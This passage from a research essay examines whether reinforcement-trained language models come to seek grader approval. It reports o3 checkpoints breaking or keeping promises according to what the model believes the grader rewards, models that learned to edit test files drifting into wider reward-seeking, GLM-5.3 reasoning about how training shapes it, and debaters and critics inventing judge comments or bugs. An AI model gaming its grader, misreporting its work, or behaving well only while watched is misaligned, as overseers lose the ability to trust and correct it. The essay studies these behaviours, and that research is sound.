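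They first checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. It generally identified the right party, though the model trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one o3 training run. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three points of programming style, six pairs of authorities and the two ways each pair could disagree. Over 14 programming tests, the grader's influence relative to the other authorities grew during training, while the balance among the others changed little.

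The same method gave a more striking result for honesty. In this test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then can't finish its programming task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The rates of broken promises were:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
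|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would break more promises in the second column than in the first. The late checkpoint broke them less often in the second, by 78 percentage points. There, it mostly gave up the task, against its leadership's supposed wishes, when it believed honesty would score better. This behavior comes close to Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer, an agent that prefers reward without the task.

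It doesn't meet the standard he set for being wrong, because keeping a promise is not an attempt to influence the reward signal. Other reasons for caution are that the evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. At the early checkpoint, both versions broke far fewer promises than before they read the documents, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent. But that doesn't easily explain why the gap between their rates became so much larger.

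Even so, the result counts against the expectation Turner and Shah shared, because training on scores seems to have made this model care more about what its grader would score highly, though no one intended it to. The result is also a problem for Shah's remedy of a better grader. If a grader is accurate, an agent that wants its approval and an agent that wants the intended result earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. A better grader removes the advantage approval-seeking gets from the grader's mistakes, but it doesn't train the motive away.

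### From particular tricks to wider misbehavior

Turner's distinction between finding loopholes and wanting reward would be less useful if learning to find loopholes led models to want reward. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, which both had learned to pass by editing the test files. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b developed reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

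The implanted documents never mentioned editing test files, and gpt-oss-120b also changed how it wrote lists when it believed this would affect its score. The training had therefore taught it something more general than a trick. A habit and an explicit aim at the score seem to have developed together, as Shah's argument from mistaken rewards gives reason to fear.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in different situations. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as models coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. It could also be that a model that has cheated comes to act like the sort of character who cheats, without wanting any score. Either way, the finding supports Shah's claim that a fooled grader can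 instill something worse than the behavior it rewarded. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that it isn't learning to defy anyone.

By contrast, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no wider misbehavior in the o3 run when they gave it some of the same tests, and successful cheating in its training environments stayed very rare. A model can evidently become more attentive to its grader without cheating much or becoming generally malicious. Developers who watch only for cheating could miss this change.

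### Reasoning about what training will do

An agent with goals other than high scores might still care about its scores, because they determine how training changes it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons this way without prompting. When it believes it is in training, it may consider that a bad action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, or consider what kind of agent it wants to be.

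The model seems to be protecting goals that it believes its developers intended, rather than cheating out of habit or seeking a high score. This fits Turner's picture of an agent that values something other than reward. But an agent with a wrong goal could reason the same way, behave well while graders are watching, and keep the goal. A value-executor that understands its training therefore has a reason to mislead its grader that value-child never had. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of earlier metagaming and reward-seeking. If they are right, protecting a goal and seeking reward are less separate in practice than in Turner's account.

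### Models trained by debate or by AI judges

None of these experiments tested a model trained by debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling. In DeepMind's debate runs, the debater Alice made up comments from the judge. This shows that Alice had learned what worked on the judge, but habit would explain the fake comments as well as a desire for the judge's approval would. The bugs that OpenAI's CriticGPT invented don't settle the question either, since they could be a side effect of rewarding it for finding real ones.

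The closest evidence comes from the constitution-trained models, because the last stage of their training used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. Khursheed and colleagues had included some arbitrary preferences in the constitution, such as favoring American companies over foreign ones, and after training the models almost always followed them. When asked why, a model that had learned to follow rules because its constitution assigned them cited the constitution, and a model that had learned to value American interests cited those interests. Neither explanation was about the judge, as Turner and Shah would have predicted. But the models had also been trained on many documents giving these reasons, so they may have been repeating them.

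Training with the judge generalized less well to honesty. On a separate test, the models lied less often during the earlier stages, but the rate returned almost to its original level after training with the judge. In a test of AI agents, two of the three versions also took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model.

Researchers could apply the belief test to debate. They could teach two copies of Alice that her judge prefers opposite styles of proof, and that users prefer whichever style the judge doesn't, then compare how much the copies' proof styles differ before and after debate training. An opponent who exposes Alice's tricks would stop them from earning reward, but her reward would still be the judge's verdict, so a rise in her accuracy wouldn't show whether she had learned to care about accuracy or the verdict.
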